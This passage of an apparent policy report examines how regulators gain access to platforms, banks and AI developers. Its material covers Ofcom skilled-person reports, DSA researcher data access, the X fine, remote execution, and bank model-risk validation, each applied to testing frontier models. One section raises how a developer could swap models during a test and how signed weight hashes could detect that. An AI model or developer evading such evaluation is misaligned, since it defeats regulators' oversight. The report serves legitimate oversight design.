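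Ofcom's limited capacity is another reason to use outside experts. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that it had taken on 450 people for online safety and needed more resources. That week, he said, Ofcom's head of legal was in court as one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Under section 104, Ofcom could add a team of data scientists to a case and charge the company for them, but it would still need staff who could write precise questions and recognise poor answers.

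### Experts for frontier models

Of the UK powers described so far, the skilled person's report comes closest to what an evaluator of a frontier model needs. An expert with a right to reasonable assistance can do the trial and error that elicitation requires. They could ask the developer for a helpful-only version of the model on the first day and for fine-tuning a week later, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Listing such requests in the law as examples of reasonable assistance would help, because a developer would probably contest them.

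The EU AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Finding suitable experts is harder than creating the power. The specialists who know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities mostly work for AI developers, government institutes or a few small organisations such as METR. The small organisations rely on developers' goodwill for access, so one that publishes a damning report may wait longer for the next model. Some of their staff may also hope to work for a developer later.

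A statutory appointment would reduce this dependence, since a developer could no longer shut out an evaluator it disliked. Evaluators could still rely on developers for money or future jobs. A regulator could require experts to disclose payments, free computing credits and shares in AI companies, and could forbid them to take a job with the developer for a year after the report.

Strict independence rules could leave nobody eligible to appoint, however. If a law copied the Digital Services Act's 12-month ban, an organisation that a developer had paid to test its models in March could not audit the same risks in September. That might exclude the people who know the model best. Because there are so few evaluators, I would start by requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest and letting the regulator decide which ones disqualify them, then tighten the rules as the field grows.

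The large accountancy firms have enough staff to fill the gap, but they also have commercial ties to AI developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its 470,000 employees. These firms could still check whether a developer followed its written safety procedures, which resembles the work they do for platforms. They seem less suited to testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

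Government institutes have the skills and don't need developers' money. The UK's AI Security Institute could in principle act as an expert for a British regulator. But it tests models by agreement with the companies, and they might share less voluntarily if its staff could return with compulsory powers.

Speed is a problem for both designs. Promontory took two years and eight months to report on Royal Bank of Scotland, and in that time a developer might replace its best model several times. An annual audit could miss a model that was released and withdrawn between two visits. Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as security controls and the way a company decides whether a model is safe to release.

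To get a report on a particular model, the regulator would need experts who could start within days. It could copy the FCA's panel and settle fees, conflicts of interest and security clearance in advance. It could also set a deadline of, say, six weeks and ask the experts to warn it early of anything serious.

Publication would also need different treatment. A report on a model's biological abilities might contain instructions that would help an attacker, so publishing it in full would be reckless. But if the whole report stayed secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the search was thorough. The expert could publish which version of the model they examined, what kinds of access they had, how many hours they spent, any requests the developer refused and their overall conclusion, and give the dangerous details only to the regulator.

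## Researchers' access to platform data in secure environments

Academic researchers choose their own questions, whereas a skilled person answers a regulator's question and a platform's auditor works through a list of legal duties. Researchers may therefore find a harm that neither the regulator nor the company has thought to look for. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets them obtain non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU or how well the platforms' measures against those risks work. The coordinator in the platform's home country vets the researcher and, if it approves the project, demands the data from the platform.

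### An application for TikTok's data

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their own application, which was one of the first. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers and money-making live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The team asked for public posts from particular accounts or with particular hashtags, which were hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's research interface. It also asked for data that TikTok doesn't publish, such as records of videos reshared outside the app, posts that users had reported, and internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

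The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's online application portal opened. EU researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country or the platform's, but their own coordinator only gives an opinion. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, was responsible for the decision under Irish law.

The answer came on 19 February 2026. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions, and the team had failed five of them:

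| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Not proved |
| Independence from commercial interests | Too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Met |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | Not sufficiently proved |
| Need for the data and the time frames requested | Not sufficiently justified |
| A focus on systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Met |
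| Commitment to publish the results free of charge | Unclear what the team would publish, given data protection |

The first failure occurred because the researchers sent proof of their university jobs in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts.

Goanta and Iamnitchi put much of the blame on themselves because they had prepared the application like a request for a research grant. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They had also applied before the regulators issued much of their guidance.

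### The platform's right to object

If the Irish regulator had approved the project, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", which sets the start and end dates and the form of access. The regulator publishes a summary of the request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out this procedure and fills in the details of Article 40(4).

TikTok could then have asked for changes on the grounds that it didn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes has to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would be enough for the research.

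The coordinator decides whether to change the request. On the second ground, it considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and how far the planned safeguards would reduce it. A platform's commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify more secure access. TikTok might argue, for example, that data on reported posts would help spammers avoid its moderators. The coordinator could keep the request but require the researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment.

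A platform's claim that the data doesn't exist is harder to check. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues needn't be complete. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) points out that the researcher and the coordinator may both know too little about a platform's records to contradict it.

A platform that loses the argument can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and it keeps the final decision if the talks fail. Either side can also go to court. The time limits add up:

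| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

Van de Kerkhof puts the total at up to 150 working days, but this leaves out the 25 that can pass before mediation begins. With those included, a researcher could wait about eight months even if everyone met every time limit, which would leave about four months of a one-year contract to do the work.

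### Working inside a secure processing environment

The coordinator chooses how the researcher gets the data. It can have the platform send the data through an interface, or require a secure processing environment, in which approved people analyse data without taking it away. The platform or a third party can run the environment. The coordinator must first obtain documents showing that the operator:

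- limits the risk that anyone will read, copy, change or remove data without permission;
- gives each researcher an individual login that opens only the data in the request;
- keeps logs that allow a later check of everything done in the environment;
- provides enough computing power for the project.

The platform must also explain its data, for instance with codebooks and lists of changes to its systems. It can't stop researchers from using standard analytical tools unless the request allows it to. The coordinator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, as the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes.

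A platform that runs the environment may be able to tell from the logs which suspicions the researchers are testing. An independent operator would be better for research that could embarrass the platform. But many universities lack a suitable system of their own. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), only 39% of the 116 respondents had access to one.

### Records but not experiments

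Researchers can request a wide range of records. The delegated regulation's examples include what individual users saw and did, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, advertising prices, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, include internal documents among the records researchers can request. Van de Kerkhof thought it unclear whether researchers could get internal documents or a platform's inferences about its users, such as a guess that someone is pregnant.

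However, Article 40 doesn't let researchers make a platform run an experiment, whereas the CMA can order a firm to treat some users differently. Suppose TikTok's records showed that people who saw many videos about a candidate were twice as likely to follow that candidate. The videos may have persuaded them, or TikTok may have chosen the videos because these people already liked the candidate. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by removing the videos from the feeds of a random group. The regulation lists the results of a platform's A/B tests among the data that researchers can request, but platforms design those tests to answer their own questions.

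Researchers who want to run a new experiment still need the platform's agreement. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics to switch more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its normal feed during the study to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group did not see Meta's usual feed.

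### Eleven months without an approval

The delegated regulation took effect on 29 October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, with topics including illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official told Brandstätter, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), that no researcher had yet obtained data but that the process was improving.

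As of mid-September, coordinators had still approved none of researchers' applications for data access. Bruns (2026) reports this figure in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

Researchers had planned to use the system much more than they did. Of the 116 people who answered the Irish survey in spring 2025, 103 expected to apply within a year of its opening. They planned 602 applications, including 448 in the first six months, which is nine times the number that coordinators received from all researchers in almost seven months. Respondents had recruited one another through research networks, so they were probably keener than most, and their plans did not commit them to applying. But the gap is too large for enthusiasm alone to explain.

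The survey suggests other reasons. When asked what might stop them, 58% of respondents named a lack of secure funding, 47% the application process, 45% the compliance requirements, and 43% fear of legal, personal or safety repercussions from doing research on the platforms.

Researchers who do apply must request data they have never seen, and Weller called the platforms' data catalogues superficial. They must also file a separate application for each platform. A team comparing the seven platforms that survey respondents most wanted to study would therefore need seven approvals, all from the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 platforms designated at the time of the survey.

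Regulators say the process was difficult at first but is getting easier as they publish guidance. Weller said regulators examine applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that incomplete applications like theirs lengthen the queue. While the rules were being written, platforms argued that their data was too sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller observed that the same platforms regularly sell data.

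Some caution makes sense, because a leak of people's viewing histories could discredit the whole system. But the delay so far came before platforms could use their right to object, and researchers will wait longer if platforms object often.

### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate right to a platform's publicly visible data, in real time where technically possible. Studying an influence campaign may require millions of posts, far more than the few hundred a person can read. Researchers apply directly to the platform and don't need to belong to a university.

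This avoids the queue in Dublin but lets the platform decide who may study it. Of the 27 survey respondents who had used a platform's own access programme, two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none.

Researchers' access to data accounted for €40 million of the €120 million that the Commission fined X in December 2025, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X approved nobody before 26 January 2024, about five months after the duty to provide access began, as Fabbri (2026) describes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. By May 2024, it had accepted fewer than one application in twenty. Only three employees handled applications, all part-time.

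The Commission objected to X's rules as well as its slowness. X had rejected researchers because they were based outside the EU, but the Act only requires the research to contribute to understanding risks in the EU. X also wanted projects to be "directly and exclusively" about such risks. It could therefore turn down a study of election interference in several countries even if some were EU members. The Commission held that wider data is acceptable where it helps to explain the risk in Europe.

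X gave successful applicants up to a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had offered, and steered those it rejected towards paid access. The Commission found the quota too small and held that access must be free for researchers. It found no breach in how long access lasted. It also held that X could not use its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping public posts. Researchers don't need X's permission before scraping, though X may block them until they show they are eligible.

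X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. MLex's *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* reports that they object to how the Commission handled evidence and access to documents, which X's advisers had already complained about during the investigation. The court can take a long time over cases under the Act, and ruled only in October 2026 on one that the pornography site Stripchat had brought in 2024 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

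X has meanwhile promised changes, including free access, faster decisions and an end to the contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers. The Commission accepted X's plan on 16 July 2026 and gave it six months to carry out the changes, to be followed by an independent audit. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit.

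Like X, TikTok and Meta are in difficulty over access to public data. The Commission reached preliminary findings against both in October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.

### Analysing data without seeing it

In a secure processing environment, researchers can usually look at the data. With remote execution, they write code that runs on data they never see. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for this, has tried it with platforms and AI evaluators. The usual procedure has four steps:

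1. The company provides a mock dataset, with the same structure as the real one but invented values.
2. The researcher writes code, tests it on the mock data and submits it.
3. The company reviews the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real data.
4. The company checks the result and releases it to the researcher.

The last check is necessary because two harmless results can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a researcher learns that 1,000 users watched 42,000 minutes of video in total, and that the same group without Anna watched 41,910. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that Anna watched 90 minutes. A reviewer who looked at each result separately would miss this.

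OpenMined tested the method with Dailymotion and LinkedIn under the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France launched to combat online extremism after the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks. Outside researchers could study the platforms' recommendations while the underlying data stayed with the companies.

In a later trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenMined tested a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The enclave was meant to hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a secret one, so it provides little evidence about the cost or speed of testing a frontier model this way.

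An enclave could also make it harder for a developer to swap models during a test. The processor can sign a record that includes the hash of the weights file it ran, and a regulator can compare that hash with the one the developer declared. A match would not prove that customers are using the same file.

Remote execution suits planned tests better than exploration. If each piece of code takes a day to approve, a tester with 20 working days gets 20 attempts, whereas elicitation may take hundreds. The company can also delay an analysis it dislikes, unless the law gives the power to approve code to someone else.

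Engineers call an isolated computer system a "sandbox", but a "regulatory sandbox" is different from any of these arrangements. In a regulatory sandbox, a company volunteers to try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with a limited number of customers, and gets advice and sometimes relief from certain rules or fines. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial products in 2016, and the EU AI Act provides for AI regulatory sandboxes. A company with something to hide needn't apply, so these schemes can't replace compulsory access.

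### Opening frontier models to researchers

Independent vetting would be useful for frontier models, because developers now choose most of the outsiders who test them. X's record shows the risk of letting a company decide who may study it. Article 40(4) gives that decision to a public authority, and a law on frontier models could do the same.

The eligibility rules would need some changes. Article 40(4) is open to universities and to other bodies whose main purpose is research, if they are non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research or have an officially recognised public-interest mission. A non-profit such as METR might qualify, but many commercial evaluators would not. Universities anywhere in the world can apply, and van de Kerkhof worries about those under political pressure, giving Russia as an example. A regulator would need stricter background checks before letting anyone use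 a model without safeguards.

Secure processing environments are an even better precedent for frontier models. Researchers could work on a model while its weights stayed on the developer's servers, and the rule against restricting standard tools could protect methods such as fine-tuning. If a developer objected that access would expose trade secrets, the regulator could tighten the conditions of access instead of abandoning the test. But the required computing power would be expensive, so the law would have to specify who pays for it.

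A law on access to AI models should not copy Article 40's limit to existing records. An experiment on a recommender changes what real people see, which is a good reason for caution, but researchers can retrain a copy of an AI model and delete it afterwards without affecting any user. If the law offered only "data", as Article 40 does, it might give researchers logs of old conversations but no right to ask the model new questions.

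Slow approval is a serious problem for dangerous-capability tests. The 80 working days allowed for the first decision are four times the minimum period that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest level of access. A developer might release a model months before the regulator approves a project to test it. Part of the delay arises because the regulator vets researchers afresh for each project under Article 40(4). A regulator could instead vet them in advance, like the experts on the FCA's panel, and take only a few days to decide on a particular test.

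The existing timetable is less of a problem for research on slow changes, such as whether people come to depend on a chatbot over several years. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, which may give researchers a way to obtain records for such a study.

The duty to publish is harder to adapt. Publication lets others check the work and gives academics a reason to apply, since their careers depend on it. But academics, like appointed experts, could not safely publish dangerous biological details. Goanta and Iamnitchi already doubt that ordinary journal articles suit the most sensitive platform data, and they suggest new forms of peer review. For a dangerous-capability test, reviewers could read the full paper and rerun the analysis inside the same secure environment before the journal published a redacted version. Universities would also have to give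 researchers credit for work that most of their colleagues could not read.

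## How bank supervisors control model risk

Bank supervisors return to the same banks every year, whereas an academic with access to a platform's data moves on after finishing the project. Supervisors let the bank test most of its models itself and check that it does so properly. They are stricter about the models a bank uses to calculate its own capital requirement, which in many countries need a supervisor's approval before use.

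### The 2011 US guidance

For 15 years the main American text on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates.

Under SR 11-7, a bank should keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those recently retired. If the bank has a model that predicts which credit card customers will default within a year, the inventory should list it, so that an examiner can learn that it exists.

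The next step is model validation, in which people who neither built the model nor use it check that it is sound. They should have no stake in the result. They start by assessing the design, or what the guidance calls its "conceptual soundness". For example, if the model treats a customer's brand of phone as a sign of risk, the developers need to show evidence for that choice.

The validators then compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 customers (2%) would default, and 260 did. If customers defaulted independently, the standard error would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 14. The excess of 60 is more than four times that, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. But a recession pushes many people into default together, so the validators still have to work out whether the excess came from a flaw in the model or from a bad year for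 the economy.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. It should catch, for example, a bank that starts lending to students using a model built on data about homeowners. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year.

The guidance calls this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. A competent validator without influence may achieve nothing, because the trading desk can ignore the report.

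In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's investment office was breaching a limit on trading risk when it switched to a new model that halved its estimated daily loss, from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's model reviewers approved the change while the office pressed them to hurry. One of the spreadsheets behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The office lost more than $6 billion that year. These details come from the bank's own review and a US Senate investigation, both published in 2013.

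### What examiners look at

Supervisors mostly examine the bank's process for managing model risk. US law generally requires an on-site examination of each insured bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition, so examiners can ask about a model without first suspecting a problem. They can pick a model from the bank's inventory, read the validators' report and ask what the bank did about each problem. For example, if the validators warned in March that the credit card model understated losses and nobody had changed it by November, the examiner has found a serious weakness without running the model.

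Relying on a bank's own validators saves the supervisor much work, because a large bank may have thousands of models. But this approach can fail if the validators miss a fault, or if the supervisor learns of a fault and does not insist on a repair.

The second happened at Silicon Valley Bank. In 2022 the bank's model of interest rate risk showed that the bank was breaching its own limits. Managers changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

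### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance. Each agency issued the new text under its own number: SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and FIL-15-2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main steps but loosens many of the expectations around them:

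| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method that fits the definition | Only "complex" methods |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
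| Validators | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | The rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because a 2021 regulation already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, which isn't law. A footnote also preserves the agencies' power to act against legal violations and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

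An examiner who objects that a bank skipped a step therefore has to show that skipping it was unsafe. That takes longer than showing that the bank skipped it, and is harder to do before the model has caused a loss.

The looser approach is defensible. A lender with $2 billion in assets and four simple models gains little from doing as much paperwork as a global bank, and the agencies argue that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate their models every year (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

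In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks. The objection has some force for model risk, because supervisors seldom test models themselves and so depend heavily on being able to criticise a bank's process before anything goes wrong.

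### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complained that this left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributed the exclusion to the technology changing too fast for any fixed framework to keep up.

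Both points are fair, but the gap covers the models that banks know least about validating. An OCC report from the spring, summarised in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), warned that advanced AI is hard to explain and that methods for validating it are still evolving. It also said that banks might make more use of generative and agentic AI for important financial decisions.

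In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They had already issued a broad request on the subject in 2021 (Troutman, 2021). In July the consultancy CRA still called the new one "planned" (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026), and by early December there was no public sign of it. Even when it appears, it will impose no rules (The Daily Record, 2026).

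On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, titled after the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

In a nonbinding framework, the OCC (2026) suggests ranking each use of AI by what could go wrong and how much the bank lets the system do alone, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may need to adapt validation for systems that can answer the same question differently each time and for those that a vendor keeps updating. Banks may also need to monitor both average performance and rare events that could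 cause serious harm.

State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group similarly published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US federal regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Because supervisors already have a general right to examine banks, they could ask these questions before anyone had agreed on what good practice is.

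### The Bank of England's SS1/23

The UK text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking them by risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and what to do when a model performs badly. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its overall system for managing model risk.

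SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. It counts a method as a model even if the output is qualitative, so a language model that summarises loan applications could qualify. The 2011 American definition required a quantitative output, so it arguably would not have covered such a tool even without the 2026 exclusion.

SS1/23 doesn't set separate rules for AI either. If an AI model is complex or hard to explain, the bank should give it a higher risk rating and validate it more strictly. SS1/23 therefore avoids the American gap, but it doesn't explain how to validate a language model. If the regulator doubts a bank's answer, it can commission a section 166 report from a skilled person.

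European supervisors are also preparing for cases where validation fails. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the supervisors fear that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than expected.

### Approval before use

Capital rules are the stronger precedent. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Supervisors set the amount as a percentage of "risk-weighted assets", in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

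Banks can gain from models that underestimate their risks, because lower estimates reduce the capital they must hold. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company that has no credit rating. Under the standard rules, the loan has a risk weight of 100%, so at a minimum capital ratio of 8% the bank needs €8 million of capital. If the bank's own model justifies a weight of 50%, the bank needs only €4 million.

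EU banks need a supervisor's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and to make material changes to those models. A bank that wants to use its own credit ratings must normally have used a broadly similar system to manage its risks for at least three years. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, has also limited how much a bank can lower its required capital by using its own models. Under the committee's latest rules, which many countries are still phasing in, these models can't reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure the standard method would give.

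Approval puts the burden of proof on the bank. If the bank withholds a document, the supervisor can decline to approve the model without having to prove a breach or collect a fine. Refusing is also easier for the supervisor because the bank can keep operating with the standard weights.

The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also has several options between approval and refusal. It can make a non-binding recommendation or set an obligation with a deadline. It can impose a "limitation", which restricts the model's use or raises the bank's capital requirement until the bank fixes the problem. If the bank doesn't comply, the ECB can withdraw permission.

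### The ECB's review of internal models

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that different banks' models produced different capital requirements for similar risks. In 2016 the ECB started a review of models already in use. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, of models that estimate losses from market movements and from borrowers and trading partners that fail to pay.

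The investigators reported more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them in the top two of four severity grades. Severe findings were especially common for estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults. Among models for loans to households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that checked this estimate produced at least one severe finding, compared with 67% of those that checked the estimated probability of default. One likely reason is that a bank learns within a year whether a borrower has defaulted, but may need several more years to find out how much it can recover.

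The review led to 253 decisions, 74% of which contained at least one limitation. The ECB estimated that the limitations and the model changes it approved would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by 12%, or about €275 billion. If banks held capital worth 10% of their risk-weighted assets, they would need about €27.5 billion of extra capital to support that increase.

The banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points and a median of 0.51. For a bank with €14 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the average fall would take the ratio from 14% to 13.29%, the same effect as adding about €5.3 billion of risk-weighted assets.

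These results are good evidence that supervisors need to inspect models directly. The models had already been approved, yet investigators still found faults that changed how much capital banks needed. However, the number of findings exaggerates the problem. Some arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, and the ECB says about one-third had a material effect on capital or controls. It also concluded that banks could keep using internal models.

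Banks had 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of the obligations to fix their models, and longer to meet about a third, so the ECB used limitations to protect against losses in the meantime.

Some models had too little data for anyone to judge them well. Large companies and other banks rarely default, so a lender may have only a few cases from which to estimate its losses. Of the investigations into models for such loans, 96% produced a severe finding. The ECB often responded by overriding the model with a more cautious figure. The Basel Committee's latest rules go further and no longer let banks use their own estimates of losses after default for some of these loans.

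### The Basel backtest

Trading models are easier to check because they make a prediction every day. Each prediction is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, and supervisors count a "breach" whenever the bank exceeds it. The Basel Committee's test sorts models into three zones by their number of breaches over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

A correct model should have 2.5 breaches on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches is

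*P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ*

where *p* is the chance of a breach on one day and *C(250, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01. For a model whose "99%" estimate really covers only 98% of days, *p* is 0.02. Adding up the probabilities gives:

| Zone | Breaches | Correct model (99%) | Faulty model (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% |
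| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3% |

The faulty model, which has breaches twice as often as it should, lands in the green zone 44% of the time. About one correct model in nine lands in the yellow or red zone.

Because of this uncertainty, the Committee made the penalty gradual. Under its original 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its loss estimate by at least three to get its capital requirement. Five breaches raised the multiplier to 3.4, and nine raised it to 3.85. At ten, the multiplier rose to 4, and the supervisor would normally presume the model was faulty.

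Moving the boundary doesn't solve the problem. If the yellow zone began at four breaches, the faulty model would pass only 26% of the time, but 24% of correct models would fail. Using more data works better: over 1,000 days, with the boundary at 15 breaches, the faulty model would pass about 10% of the time and about 8% of correct models would fail. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank may have changed both the model and what it trades.

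The test also doesn't account for the size of a loss. If the estimate is £10 million, a loss of £11 million and a loss of £1 billion each count as one breach. Supervisors therefore use backtesting alongside investigations of how the model works. Although trading models undergo this daily comparison, about 60% of the ECB's investigations of market risk models found at least one severe problem with the method for estimating losses.

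### When the bank can't see inside the model

Banks buy many of their models from other companies. Under the 2011 guidance, validation applied equally to bought models and those a bank built itself. Under the 2026 guidance, regulators also expect banks to validate vendors' models or have an outside party do it. But the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology. The bank should still try to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and then compare its results with actual outcomes.

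A bank can test a credit score it buys from a vendor without knowing the formula, by checking whether people with low scores default more often. It would have more trouble finding a fault if the vendor had built the score on data from an economic boom and wouldn't disclose this, because the fault might not show until the next recession.

Frontier models make model risk harder for banks to control. Most banks that use a closed model have only black-box access to it, and the developer can change the model while the bank is using it. Suppose a bank uses one to extract borrowers' incomes from scanned tax returns. Staff could check 500 returns by hand every month and compare the error rate with earlier months, which would show whether the model does that job well and whether an update has made it worse. These checks would not show whether the same model can help someone make a pathogen, and the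 bank has no reason to test for that.

The model's most dangerous abilities have to be examined at the developer, because thousands of customers could each validate their own use in this way without anyone testing those abilities.

### Bank-style supervision of AI developers

An inventory would be the easiest part of bank supervision to copy. A developer could list every frontier model it is training, using internally or selling, including helpful-only versions, along with the tests and safeguards for each. The 2011 guidance covered models still in development, which matters more for AI because the risk begins before launch. A list would also help with omissions such as X's failure to mention Grok in its annual risk reports. A company could still leave a model off the list, but a missing entry is easier to prove than a badly framed risk assessment.

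Independent validation could work at AI companies with some changes. Staff at many of them own shares, so almost everyone has a stake in whether a model goes on sale. The validators could report to the board instead of the head of research, and the company could tell the regulator whenever managers overruled them. JPMorgan's reviewers might have held out longer if an examiner was going to read about the pressure on them.

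Examining only the process would be a mistake with frontier models. Bank examiners can use decades of experience with credit models to judge whether a validator's method was sensible, but methods for testing frontier models are much newer, and a developer could carefully follow a procedure built around a weak test. The regulator would need enough skill to repeat some of the tests itself, as the ECB's teams investigated models instead of just reading about them.

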